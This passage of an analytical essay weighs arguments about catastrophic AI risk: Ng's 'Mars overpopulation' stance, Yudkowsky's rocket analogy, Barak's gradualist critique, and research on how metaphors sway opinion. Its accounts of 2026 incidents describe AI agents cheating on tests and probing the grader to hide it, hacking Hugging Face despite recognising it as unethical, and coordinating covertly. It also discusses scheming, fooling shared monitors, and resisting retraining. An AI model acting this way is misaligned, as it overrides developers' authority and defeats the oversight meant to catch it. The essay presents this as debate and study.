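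These calculations assume that a year of work achieves as much today as it would later. Ng disputes this in his second claim. Suppose that, in the 15-year case, ten years of early research achieve only as much as one year will once better systems exist. Starting now then brings the finish forward by one year instead of ten, and cuts the chance of being unready from 16.1% to 15.5%.

Whether that is worth paying for depends on the stakes. If being unready would cost $1 trillion, 0.6 percentage points is worth about $6 billion. Ten years of early research at $100 million a year would cost $1 billion, well below that amount, but at $1 billion a year it would cost $10 billion, more than it saved. If none of the early work would be useful later, waiting is right no matter how near the danger is.

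Researchers can't tell which case they are in unless some of them try, so a small early effort is reasonable even for people who think Ng is probably right. His tolerance for committees fits that approach. His remark is a better reason for most AI researchers to do something else than for nobody to start.

### Ng's position since 2023

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, calling for that risk to be "a global priority". Ng replied on Twitter that he did not see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, according to Fox Business' *Andrew Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk' of human extinction*. He accepted that AI could cause other harms, including bias, job losses and concentration of power.

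That December, he estimated the risk in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. In his scenario, three things would have to happen: a leading AI system adopts a goal involving the end of humanity (a chance of less than 1 in 1,000 over the next century), other leading systems fail to stop it (less than 1 in 100), and it gains the means to kill everyone (less than 1 in 100). Multiplying these figures gives a chance of less than 1 in 10 million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and asked Congress to fund government agencies to study such scenarios properly, whereas he had earlier said that nobody could do useful work on the question.

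The result depends heavily on the guesses. If the first two chances were 1 in 10, the total would be 1 in 10,000, a thousand times higher. Ng supported his first figure partly by arguing that advanced systems already knew that people wanted them to obey the law and avoid harm. In July 2026, during a security test, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026), published by Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the agents recognised the intrusion as unethical and went ahead anyway. The incident shows that a system can know what people want and still not do it, but it doesn't provide a better figure, because hacking a company to do well on a test is very different from trying to end humanity.

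Ng remains unconvinced that AI could cause human extinction. According to NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*, he told Bloomberg TV in September 2026 that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science", but accepted that AI brings cybersecurity risks. NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026) reports that in October he accused companies of using fear to get publicity, impress investors and secure rules against free competing models. Those motives are a good reason to check the companies' claims, but they don't make the claims false.

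In the October talk he also said the Hugging Face attack revealed "engineering problems to be solved". He compared AI to aircraft, which engineers made safer by repeatedly finding and fixing faults, and said "we are now in the middle of that process with AI". Overpopulation on Mars was a problem nobody could work on yet, so this is a large change in his position, though he has not changed his mind about extinction. He now disagrees with Russell mainly over whether fixing faults as they appear will be enough, which depends on how hard it is to make AI safe.

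### Safeguards tied to capability

Many people building AI think the danger could be much closer than Ng did in 2015. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*, though he considers the risk from current models low. Current forecasts for human-level AI range from a few years to a few decades. These estimates don't show that a catastrophe is coming, but Ng's "hundreds of years" now looks like a poor basis for planning.

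Developers' safety frameworks tie safeguards to what a model can do rather than to a date. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The EU's AI Act covers similar dangers, listing loss of control among systemic risks alongside weapons and cyberattacks, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*.

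A capability threshold is useful only if developers can prepare before a model crosses it. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and in September it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical one. If a safeguard for the Critical level took more than seven months to build, work on it had to start before the first High model appeared.

Developers also need to use the safeguards they already have. According to The Batch, OpenAI had monitors that follow a model's reasoning but had not switched them on for those tests. The company thinks they could have warned it of the Hugging Face attack over a day earlier. And a company can change its own rules. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

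### What early researchers achieved

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, is a direct test of Ng's second claim. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, described how a system might exploit flaws in the way people score it instead of doing the intended task. Ten years later, according to The Batch, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had already cheated on their test and were trying to learn how the grader worked so they could hide the cheating. The 2016 paper had identified the right kind of problem, but that did not prevent it.

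Another early project produced a method that developers adopted widely. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people to compare pairs of short video clips and choose the one closer to what they wanted. One model learned to predict these choices, and a second trained to earn high scores from the first. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. OpenAI later used the same approach on language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. It then used a similar method to train ChatGPT.

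Other early work has been much less useful in practice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small Californian organisation, studied the mathematics of ideal reasoning, which developers do not use to train today's language models. In 2020 the institute said that a separate research programme it began in 2017 had largely failed.

Ng could reply that the successful researchers were improving the systems of their day, as he would have advised, and that companies would soon have invented the same method to make better products. That may be true, and if so, the early start saved only a year or two. But Christiano and his colleagues were also thinking about how people could control much more capable systems, and only two years after Ng said he did not know how to work on that problem productively, they found a useful experiment to run.

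## Rockets and the difficulty of making AI safe

Ng's comparison with aircraft suggests that engineers can make AI safe by finding faults and fixing them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks this will fail once AI is far more capable than people. He compares that situation with a first flight to the Moon, most famously in his 2018 dialogue "The Rocket Alignment Problem".

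People use the comparison to make at least four claims: researchers lack the basic theory they need, AI will not acquire the right goals by luck, surprises usually make a hard project harder, and the first real attempt has to succeed. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any of them could be true without the others.

### A Moon mission without Newton

The dialogue takes place in a world whose engineers can build aircraft and simple rockets but have never discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Alfonso, a sceptic, assumes that a pilot can point a "spaceplane" at the Moon and steer as needed. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute (also MIRI), tells him that nobody knows how to plot any path to the Moon, and that a rocket pointed straight at it will not get there.

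The Moon moves about a kilometre a second, so during a three-day flight it travels about 265,000 kilometres, or 76 times its own width. Alfonso suggests aiming ahead of it, but Earth's gravity would also bend the rocket's path. His steering fins would not work in space because they steer by pushing against air.

Beth's colleagues are trying to work out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth for ever. Alfonso finds this absurd, since nobody plans to travel by cannon. Beth replies that anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. With Newton's laws, and ignoring the air, it takes one line. A ball moving in a circle of radius R at speed v accelerates towards the centre at v²/R, and gravity supplies an acceleration of g, so:

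v = √(gR) = √(9.8 × 6,370,000) ≈ 7,900 metres a second

At that speed, the ball falls 4.9 metres in the first second, but the Earth's surface curves away by the same amount, so the ball never gets closer to the ground.

The cannonball stands for MIRI's research on "tiling agents", which asked how an AI system could be confident that a successor it designed would keep its goals. Critics had complained that no real AI system would fail for lack of such mathematics. Beth replies that she is working on a simple problem that confuses her, hoping to become less confused about the hard one, and isn't designing a part for a rocket.

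### What theory left undone

The dialogue explains well why someone might study abstract problems, but it doesn't show that MIRI chose the right ones. Readers already know that calculus matters, whereas Beth admits that her work on cannonballs may lead nowhere.

Newton published his laws in 1687, 282 years before people reached the Moon. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* describes some of the work that remained. Engineers needed a fuel with enough energy to lift a rocket but stable enough not to explode on the launch pad. Chemistry guided the search, but much of it was dangerous trial and error. One candidate, tetranitromethane, tended to explode and blow off people's fingers. Researchers also tried single liquids that contained both fuel and oxidiser, but mostly gave up on them because the powerful ones exploded at random.

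Developing suitable materials was just as hard. Parts of the Space Shuttle had to withstand temperatures from −155°C to 1,650°C, and its most exposed surfaces needed a new material, reinforced carbon-carbon. Titanium was available only in laboratory quantities until the 1930s. Someone planning a Moon trip in 1800 might have guessed that better chemistry would help, but could not have known which chemicals to study.

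The essay concludes that AI safety needs both theory and experiments. Readers complained that it never explains what the fuel or the heat shield corresponds to in AI, and without that explanation it can't show which kind of work is missing. It is still a good answer to anyone who takes the dialogue to mean that AI safety is mostly theory.

Beth goes further. She gives a plan roughly no chance of reaching the Moon unless someone can explain rigorously why it should work, and even then perhaps 85% at best. But much of engineering has succeeded without that kind of explanation, from early steam engines to today's language models, which usually follow instructions because of training methods that researchers found largely by experiment. Engine builders, though, could watch a boiler burst and make a stronger one. Whether AI developers can do without theory depends on whether they will also be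 able to learn from failures and fix them.

### A small target

The Moon covers about one part in 200,000 of the whole sky, so a rocket that flew in a random direction would almost certainly miss. People who share Yudkowsky's view argue that a similarly tiny share of all possible goals are ones anyone would want a very powerful AI system to have.

However, developers do not pick goals at random. They train models on human writing and reward the behaviour they want, so what matters is how accurately they can instil the goals they intend, which the size of the target doesn't settle. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training cannot instil goals precisely enough. Steven Adler's *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* repeats one of their examples. Evolution favoured people who ate energy-rich food, which helps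 to explain why their descendants like fat and sugar, but it would have been hard to predict that people would want them frozen, as ice cream.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who in 2023 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5%, replies that evolution could not penalise a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, whereas developers can look for unwanted behaviour and train against it. His reply works for behaviour that developers can provoke and recognise in tests. The greater worry in the book is behaviour that appears only when a system has options it never had in training.

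Pope also thinks that rockets are the wrong kind of machine to compare with AI. A rocket would fail if engineers swapped its fuel tank with one of its fins, but a large neural network often works almost as well after researchers swap two neighbouring layers. Averaging the parameters of several versions of a model sometimes produces a better one. He concludes that machine learning is too strange for intuitions from rocketry to be reliable.

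Defenders answer that the comparison is about aiming the rocket rather than powering it. A network that still writes good code after researchers rearrange its layers has robust abilities, but those abilities may serve the wrong goal, just as a sturdy engine can power a badly aimed rocket. Pope's evidence would count for more if goals were as robust as abilities. That is possible because the same parameters produce both, but experiments that measure how well a damaged network performs do not test it.

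Small errors also matter more over longer distances. A shell fired one degree off course misses a target ten kilometres away by about 175 metres. Over the distance to the Moon, the same error grows to about 6,700 kilometres, almost twice the Moon's width. Similarly, a slight flaw in an AI system's goals might be harmless until the system is powerful enough to pursue them much further. Apollo's crews could fire their engines on the way to correct small errors. Developers can retrain a model, but only while they can detect the error and the model cannot stop them from correcting it.

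### Which way surprises point

Yudkowsky said in a 2023 podcast that he was bound to be wrong about something, but that this was no reason for hope. When people build their first rocket, he argued, it would be surprising if a mistake made it fly twice as high on half the fuel. A rocket needs many things to go right at once, so an unexpected fact is more likely to cause a failure than prevent one.

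Pope objects that Yudkowsky is a critic listing reasons why the rocket will crash, not its engineer, so if one of those reasons is wrong, the rocket's chances improve. Another reader suggested that a critic could be too pessimistic if, for example, they saw that the heat of re-entry would destroy an early spacecraft but didn't imagine that anyone would invent heat-resistant tiles.

Pope also found a case where Yudkowsky had overestimated the difficulty of AI research. Generative adversarial networks train one network to produce images and a second to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Yudkowsky had cited these adversarial networks as the sort of complicated idea that does not work the first time. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, said they worked within 24 hours.

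One case does not show that Yudkowsky is generally too pessimistic, and many networks of this kind were hard to train reliably. He is right about people planning their own projects, as the missed dates for Mars suggest. But his rule applies to errors in an optimistic plan, and it gives no reason to think that errors in a pessimistic argument will also make things worse.

### What a first-time success would cost

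In April 2023 SpaceX's Starship rocket blew up on its first full test flight, and Yudkowsky cited the failure on Twitter to illustrate his argument. He meant that anyone able to align a superintelligence on the first try should find it easy to launch a rocket on the first try. Many readers thought he was criticising Elon Musk for a sensible test. Nobody was on board and SpaceX learned from the flight, so the company had little reason to pay to make success nearly certain.

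In the discussion that followed, one critic accepted the comparison for the sake of argument and asked how much more it would have cost to succeed the first time. The critic thought AI companies could manage a 10% increase in their own costs, but that a doubling would be a serious problem and a tenfold increase would need a political solution. In the critic's view, the explosion showed only that avoiding every failure would have cost SpaceX at least 1%, or perhaps 10%, more.

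Another commenter expected the cost to be much higher. Even if ten times the money and time cut the chance of failure to a tenth, going from a 50% chance of failure to 1% would take fifty times as much of both, and no finite budget would reduce the chance to zero. A fifty-fold increase would undermine the critics' argument that the cost is "manageable", but neither side had data to estimate the actual increase.

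The critic's more useful point was that having no second chance is different from having no chance to experiment. A company can test engines on the ground, fly smaller rockets and run simulations before the launch that has to work. NASA's first attempt to land a Surveyor probe softly on the Moon succeeded in June 1966, and so did its first attempt at a crewed landing, after a series of test flights. The first-attempt argument therefore needs the further premise that experiments on weaker AI systems are a poor guide to stronger ones.

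SpaceX's launch also gives reason to worry that companies wouldn't make even modest sacrifices for safety. SpaceX launched before the intended launch-pad protection was ready, although no rival was close behind. The rocket wrecked the pad and threw dust over inhabited areas, and the Federal Aviation Administration grounded Starship while it investigated. AI companies have much stronger competitors, so they have more reason to hurry.

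### Faults after launch

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares use space probes to make the first-attempt argument. Engineers can test a probe on Earth for years, but they can only approximate the conditions it will meet, and they cannot reach it for repairs once it has left. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in December 1999. Investigators thought the software had most likely mistaken a jolt from the unfolding legs for touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

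Engineers can repair some faults from a distance. In 2024 NASA restored readable data from Voyager 1, some 24 billion kilometres away, by moving code out of a failed memory chip. But such repairs only work if the probe can still receive and carry out commands. In 1982 NASA lost its Viking 1 lander on Mars after an update accidentally overwrote the data that kept its antenna pointing at Earth. Controllers knew what had gone wrong but could no longer reach the lander to correct it. Developers would be in a similar position if a powerful AI system resisted retraining, though the system would be blocking the correction deliberately.

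Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, points out that a space agency can try again after a failure by spending a few more years and hundreds of millions of dollars. If a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to try again. He also considers detecting that alignment has failed and switching the system off before it can escape, but the detector and the switch would have to work the first time. He is torn, because extra layers of protection ought to help, though he would not want everyone's lives to depend on them.

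How much multiple safeguards help depends on whether they fail together. If a monitor misses one dangerous act in ten and a second, unrelated safeguard also misses one in ten, both miss only one in a hundred. But if a clever system can fool both with the same trick, the second adds no protection against it. Engineers can test whether ordinary faults get past both safeguards, but it is much harder to find out whether a system more capable than any they have tested could do so.

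### What weaker systems can reveal

The book divides AI development into "before", when AI can neither kill everyone nor prevent people from changing its goals, and "after", when it can. Researchers have to develop methods in the first period that will work in the second. The book's online supplement compares this with making a colleague called Bob the mock dictator of a town to see whether he could be trusted with a country. Bob might behave well because the townspeople could throw him out, so the trial would reveal little about what he would do with an army.

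Boaz Barak (2025), a researcher at OpenAI, thinks this division is too sharp. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he imagines a series of AI systems, all called Bob, that work as interns, then managers, mayors and governors, each a little more capable than the last. For a catastrophe to come without warning, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly, though AI systems do nothing else perfectly. Barak expects visible failures that grow in size, so people who still ended up with a catastrophe would have "had many shots and missed them all".

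AI systems perform a great many tasks, which supports his argument. If a model with hidden aims revealed them only once in a million tasks, the chance of at least one slip in ten million would be 1 − 0.999999^10,000,000, or more than 99.99%. This calculation assumes that slips are independent and that someone notices them. But copies of the same model may all make the same judgment about when misbehaviour is safe, so ten million tasks could provide no more evidence than a single test.

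A reply to Barak uses a hypothetical AI system to show how steady progress could still end suddenly. The system's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day. It behaves well for 22 days, then tries to take over when the estimate reaches 23%. A careful company might trick it into adding five points to its estimate, so that it acts on day 18, when its real chance is 18%. The company would learn a great deal, but only by accepting that chance of losing control.

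Small, smooth changes can also have abrupt effects in nuclear reactions. If each neutron leads on average to 0.99 more, a million neutrons dwindle to about 43 after a thousand generations. If each leads to 1.01, they multiply to about 21 billion. Adler notes that nuclear scientists know exactly where the threshold between these outcomes lies, whereas nobody knows at what point an AI system becomes extremely dangerous.

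The sharp division depends on assumptions about how AI will develop. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* objects that the book says very little to defend its belief that a single superintelligence will emerge suddenly and that no other system will be able to monitor or counter it. If several companies have systems of similar ability, and some of those systems are trustworthy, people may survive the first serious takeover attempt. Barak expects something like this. His critics reply that misaligned systems might cooperate, or wait for more capable successors that share their aims.

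Fixing visible failures can also make the remaining ones harder to see. Barak and several colleagues have studied scheming, in which a model pretends to follow its developers' wishes while pursuing other aims. One of those colleagues disagreed with him in the discussion of his essay, arguing that as models get better at recognising tests, and developers train them to behave well in them, observed misbehaviour should fall towards zero whether or not the underlying problem has gone away.

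Even a long run of successes would justify only limited confidence. For people who have no other information, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of failure after n consecutive successes as 1/(n + 2). After ten generations of safe models, the chance that the next one fails would still be about 8%, and it would take 98 generations to reduce it to 1%. The rule also assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, which Yudkowsky doubts. Understanding why a method works could justify more confidence than counting its successes, and this is the best remaining argument for Beth's kind of research.

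Barak seems more likely to be right that weaker systems will show some warning signs, because hiding every sign across many models and companies would be very hard. But fixing the problems they reveal wouldn't necessarily make stronger systems safe. Developers would need evidence that a remedy developed on one model still works on later ones, including models with more information about how the remedy works.

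### The incidents of 2026

During 2026, AI agents repeatedly went beyond what their developers had authorised. Besides the July attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Barak had predicted such incidents, which did real damage but fell far short of catastrophe. The agents also left plenty of evidence. METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face attack found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board.

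Pessimists can draw the opposite lesson from those messages, which show that copies of a model can cooperate on a large scale without permission. People were also slow to notice some of the failures. Anthropic's disclosure came at the end of July, but the tests dated back to April. And the book never denied that weak systems would fail visibly. Adler mentions that the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who is sceptical of catastrophic risk, already expected an AI system to escape from a laboratory one day and cause significant damage. If people on both sides expected incidents like these, the incidents are weak evidence for either side.

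Comparisons between successive models are more informative. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reported in September. People who agree with Barak can reply that testers measured the problem, as he said they would. But the more capable model did worse, which gives little reassurance about the developers' methods. The figures count completed attacks, so part of the increase may come from greater skill rather than a greater readiness to attack.

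A reader once asked Barak what the least worrying event was that would make companies pause development. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, and Anthropic reported suspending its riskier training environments for several weeks. Developers will evidently pause for something well short of a catastrophe. However, the incident behind OpenAI's September pause came about three weeks after it resumed its largest planned training run. OpenAI got a second chance, as Barak expected, but its first repairs had not been enough.

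A stronger test would be to develop a safeguard on one model, predict how well it will work on the next, and then try it without changes. A series of accurate predictions would support Barak, particularly if the newer models were good at recognising when they were being tested. If safeguards kept failing in ways nobody had predicted, the space-probe comparison would look much more apt, even if developers repaired each failure afterwards.

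AI systems could help with that work. Yudkowsky and Soares, quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*, complain that proposing to leave the alignment of superintelligence to AI is not how engineers talk "when they respect the problem". They think AI systems will be too weak to help much until they are too dangerous to trust. Barak believes AI systems can be capable enough to help while still safe enough to trust, and the trial of AI research agents by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that this is true for engineering.

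Safety researchers who can hand the engineering to AI can test a safeguard on many more models and in many more situations. But pessimists can point to the results that the original researchers rejected in that trial. A mistaken conclusion about alignment may be harder to spot than a program that doesn't run. OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern", but according to Help Net Security, more than half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. For now, people have to decide whether the results of an experiment on today's models will apply to the next ones.

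## What the comparisons do to the people who hear them

A comparison can change what people believe even if it is a poor argument. Psychologists have tried to measure how much, and in their best-known experiments people read descriptions of crime as a beast or a virus.

### One word in a crime report

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, asked 485 students how an invented city called Addison should reduce crime. Everyone read the same statistics, including a rise in murders from 330 to more than 500 a year, but half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting the city. Enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, made up 74% of proposals in the beast group and 56% in the virus group. The rest were proposals to look for the causes of crime or to make reforms such as better schools.

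These answers resemble what people say about real beasts and viruses. In a preliminary survey of 28 people, those who imagined a wild animal wanted to catch it and then cage or kill it, while those who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. Four further experiments changed where the metaphor appeared or what participants had to do.

| Where the metaphor appeared | Task | Enforcement, "beast" | Enforcement, "virus" |
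|---|---|---|---|
| Several phrases in the report | Propose a solution | 74% | 56% |
| One word in the first sentence | Propose a solution | 71% | 54% |
| One word on its own, before the report | Propose a solution | 64% | 65% |
| One word in the first sentence | Choose what to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| One word in the last sentence | Choose what to investigate | 31% | 36% |

In the third experiment, participants gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that used neither word. This made no difference, so just thinking of an animal or a disease was not enough. The metaphor also had no clear effect when it came last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people understand what they read next. If so, a speech that opens by comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution may affect listeners more than one that ends with the comparison.

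When the researchers asked the students in the first experiment which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3% chose the metaphor, and most chose the statistics.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky point out that one word moved opinion by 18 to 22 percentage points, while Republicans differed from other participants by only 8. However, an 18-point gap can arise even if the wording changes the answers of fewer than one person in five. Republicans' answers also matched the metaphor just 49% of the time, about what chance would produce, compared with 63% for everyone else.

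### The effect that came and went

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four similar experiments and found no effect of the metaphor in any of them. They used a task from Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), in which people choose from five policies instead of proposing their own, and added a neutral version that called crime a "problem".

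Steen and colleagues scored each person from 0 to 2 for how many of their top two choices involved enforcement. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 Americans, the average was 1.05 for the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the neutral version. The other three experiments had about 250 people each, too few to detect a small effect reliably. People favored enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they read. In the American experiment that measured opinions before and after, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15.

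Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the meaning of one of the five policies, a proposal for neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach, had changed. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people rated it 59 in the earlier research but 37 in 2014. Steen and colleagues had counted it as enforcement, as the 2013 study did. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, they found an effect of the metaphor in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment.

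An effect found by re-sorting the answers after a null result is weaker evidence than one predicted in advance. But Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran a new experiment that left out the disputed policy, and again found an effect. A single metaphor probably influences some people, but so slightly that the result can depend on how researchers classify one answer.

Research on metaphor in persuasion generally, not only in politics, also points to a small effect. In 2002 Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard combined earlier experiments and found an average correlation of about 0.07 between using a metaphor and changing attitudes. Squaring that figure gives about 0.005, so metaphor accounted for about half of one per cent of the variation in attitudes.

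Longer comparisons might have stronger effects. In a 2019 meta-analysis, *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, Brugman, Burgers and Vis point out that earlier overviews mostly covered experiments that varied individual words rather than underlying concepts. A comparison of AI to the Industrial Revolution often runs through a whole speech or article. The metaphors in experiments may also be unusually mild. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that scholars who analyse political language typically study more negative and extreme metaphors than experimenters do.

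### Reminders of past wars

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested historical comparisons more directly in 1981. He asked students to advise the United States on an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small democratic neighbour. Some read that refugees were fleeing in railway boxcars and that officials would hold a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read that the refugees were fleeing in small boats and that the briefing would be in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the American secretary of state during much of the Vietnam War.

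None of these details should have affected the advice, but students given reminders of the Second World War recommended stronger intervention than those given reminders of Vietnam. They did not, however, rate the crisis as more similar to the Second World War. Gilovich's result suggests that people can draw a lesson from history without noticing that they have made a comparison.

### What people compare AI to

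To test metaphors for AI, Pranav Khadpe and colleagues at Stanford University asked 260 people in 2020 to work with what seemed to be an AI system but was really a person typing the replies. Some participants first read a description that likened the system to someone highly competent, and others to someone much less able, such as a toddler. The person typing did not know which description each had read. Participants liked the system better when the description had led them to expect less. In a separate study, however, more people wanted to try a system when its description suggested competence. A grand comparison may therefore attract customers who are then disappointed by the system.

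In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked people for their own metaphors for AI. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they surveyed about 1,000 Americans in each of 12 months. Each person completed the sentence "AI is like…" and explained why. The researchers removed answers that seemed to be written by ChatGPT, which left 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group answers with similar meanings, then merged the groups by hand into 20 common metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a god and a thief.

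They also measured how human each metaphor made AI seem. A language model estimated how likely "he" or "she" was to fit in place of "AI", and how likely "it" was:

A = log(P(he or she) ÷ P(it))

Calling AI a teacher scores above zero for human-likeness because "He is a teacher" is a more probable sentence than "It is a teacher". Over the survey period, this measure rose by 34%, and a similar measure of warmth rose by 41%. Women, older people and people of colour were more likely to describe AI in human terms.

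People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less. Together, the metaphors and the measures derived from them accounted for 21% of the variation in trust and 18% of the variation in willingness to use AI. This does not show that metaphors cause trust. An illustrator who already distrusts AI companies because she thinks they took her work may choose "thief" for that reason. Participants also gave their metaphor before answering the trust questions, so writing "thief" could have made some of them answer more harshly.

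Cheng and colleagues asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, so people were unlikely to answer "the Industrial Revolution", which describes what AI might do to the world. None of these experiments compared people who read about AI and Apollo with people who read the same facts without Apollo. Researchers could test this by adapting the Addison design, for example by giving everyone the same forecast for AI and asking how much the government should spend or how strictly it should regulate. The crime studies suggest that a passing mention would have little effect, particularly on people who already have firm opinions.

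### Analogies in government

A comparison that has only a small average effect on the public could still matter if it influences the few people who make a decision. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied such a case, the United States' decision to send large numbers of ground troops to Vietnam in 1965. He argued that analogies help leaders define a situation, judge what is at stake and find a possible response. Leaders also use them to estimate whether the response will succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it brings.

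Khong argues that the Korean War had the most influence on the decision to intervene in Vietnam. In 1950 American troops had helped to stop communist North Korea from conquering the South, so intervention looked necessary and likely to work. But China had entered that war when American-led forces advanced towards its border. Khong thinks this explains why President Lyndon Johnson chose a limited ground war over an invasion of North Vietnam or much heavier bombing.

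George Ball, a senior State Department official, told his colleagues that South Vietnam differed from South Korea. South Korea had a stable government and had faced an open invasion, whereas South Vietnam had a weak government and faced an insurgency. Ball thought France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide. He was right about the differences but did not change the policy.

Sceptics suspect that leaders choose a policy first and then look for an analogy to justify it. Khong replies that officials used the same comparisons in private, and that the analogy with Korea explains the limits they put on the Vietnam War as well as the decision to fight. His evidence is good for a historical study, though nobody can know what Johnson would have done if the Korean War had never happened.

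The Manhattan Project could guide American policy on AI in a similar way. When a commission recommended a programme like it to Congress, it defined AI as a race and proposed a response, and the bomb's success makes that response look achievable. A critic who lists the differences between uranium and software may have no more success than Ball did.

Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, reviewed this kind of influence in *AI is Like…* (2023). He collected 55 analogies that describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it or use it, or what effects it has. He argues that analogies can shape a technology's development and the research on its effects, and later which problems politicians take up, how they debate them, and how legislators and judges respond.

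In the 1990s, American judges decided whether online services were liable for defamatory material partly by considering which older business the services resembled. In 1991 a federal court compared CompuServe to a library or bookshop and ruled that it was not liable for defamatory material it had no reason to know about. Four years later, a New York state court treated a rival service, Prodigy, as a publisher, and so potentially liable, because it screened users' messages. Congress overrode the second ruling in 1996.

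Analogies can also give policymakers new ideas. Hatz argues that nuclear history does this by making ambitious proposals for AI easier to discuss. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which countries would have handed all dangerous nuclear activities to an international organisation. The Soviet Union rejected it because, according to one of the works that Hatz reviews, it believed the plan would preserve American dominance. Anyone proposing international control of AI can learn from this that rivals will distrust a plan that makes one country's lead permanent.

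Another work in her review uses the space race to examine how the pursuit of prestige might drive competition between the United States and China. Apollo is more promising for this purpose than as a model for organising research, because governments can seek prestige from very different technologies.

Other proposals depend much more on the details. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the idea of mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other even after being attacked. In their version, the threat that rivals could sabotage its AI projects would deter a country from seeking dominance through superintelligence. This would require governments to know when a rival's project was becoming dangerous, but Hatz notes that critics of the nuclear comparison consider AI hard to detect. The analogy is a good reason to study the proposal but not to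 rely on it.

### Stories that ended well

Some critics think historical comparisons make AI seem safer than it is. In *Against historic normalization*, published in October 2026, the historian Adam Tooze argues that uncertain people look to history and find a story with a reassuring ending, which comforts them more because nobody states it. He says people talk more about the Manhattan Project than about Hiroshima. He accepts that a hopeful story can rally people, but thinks it also leads them to underestimate how new their situation is.

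Tooze does not discuss the Industrial Revolution or Apollo, but his argument applies to both. Everyone knows that living standards eventually rose and that the Apollo 11 crew came home. Also, no one would be left to record a technology that killed everyone, so the fact that people have survived past technologies is weak evidence that they will survive the next one.

He also cites a colleague's remark that ending the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market, whereas investors now have invested enormous sums in AI. Someone who thinks of AI as a wartime laboratory could easily overlook how expensive it would be to stop.

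In Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*, Brianna Rosen, who directs a technology policy programme at the University of Oxford, says past revolutions are poor guides to AI's speed and scale. The article adds that these comparisons give people "a false sense of security", as if they already knew how to deal with another big change. Rosen also thinks governments have too few technical staff and too little information about unreleased models. If she is right, officials cannot assume they will adapt to AI just because their predecessors adapted to factories.

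But the Industrial Revolution also offers less comforting stories. The economic historian Gregory Clark points out that Britain's working horses did well out of industrialisation for most of a century. Their number peaked at about 3.25 million in 1901, long after the first railways. Engines then replaced them, and by 1924 fewer than two million were left, because the work they could still do was not worth the cost of their feed. People who fear that AI will make human labour worthless often cite these horses. The comparison is still worrying, even though it leaves out that people can vote, own shares and claim pensions.

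### Who benefits from a grand comparison

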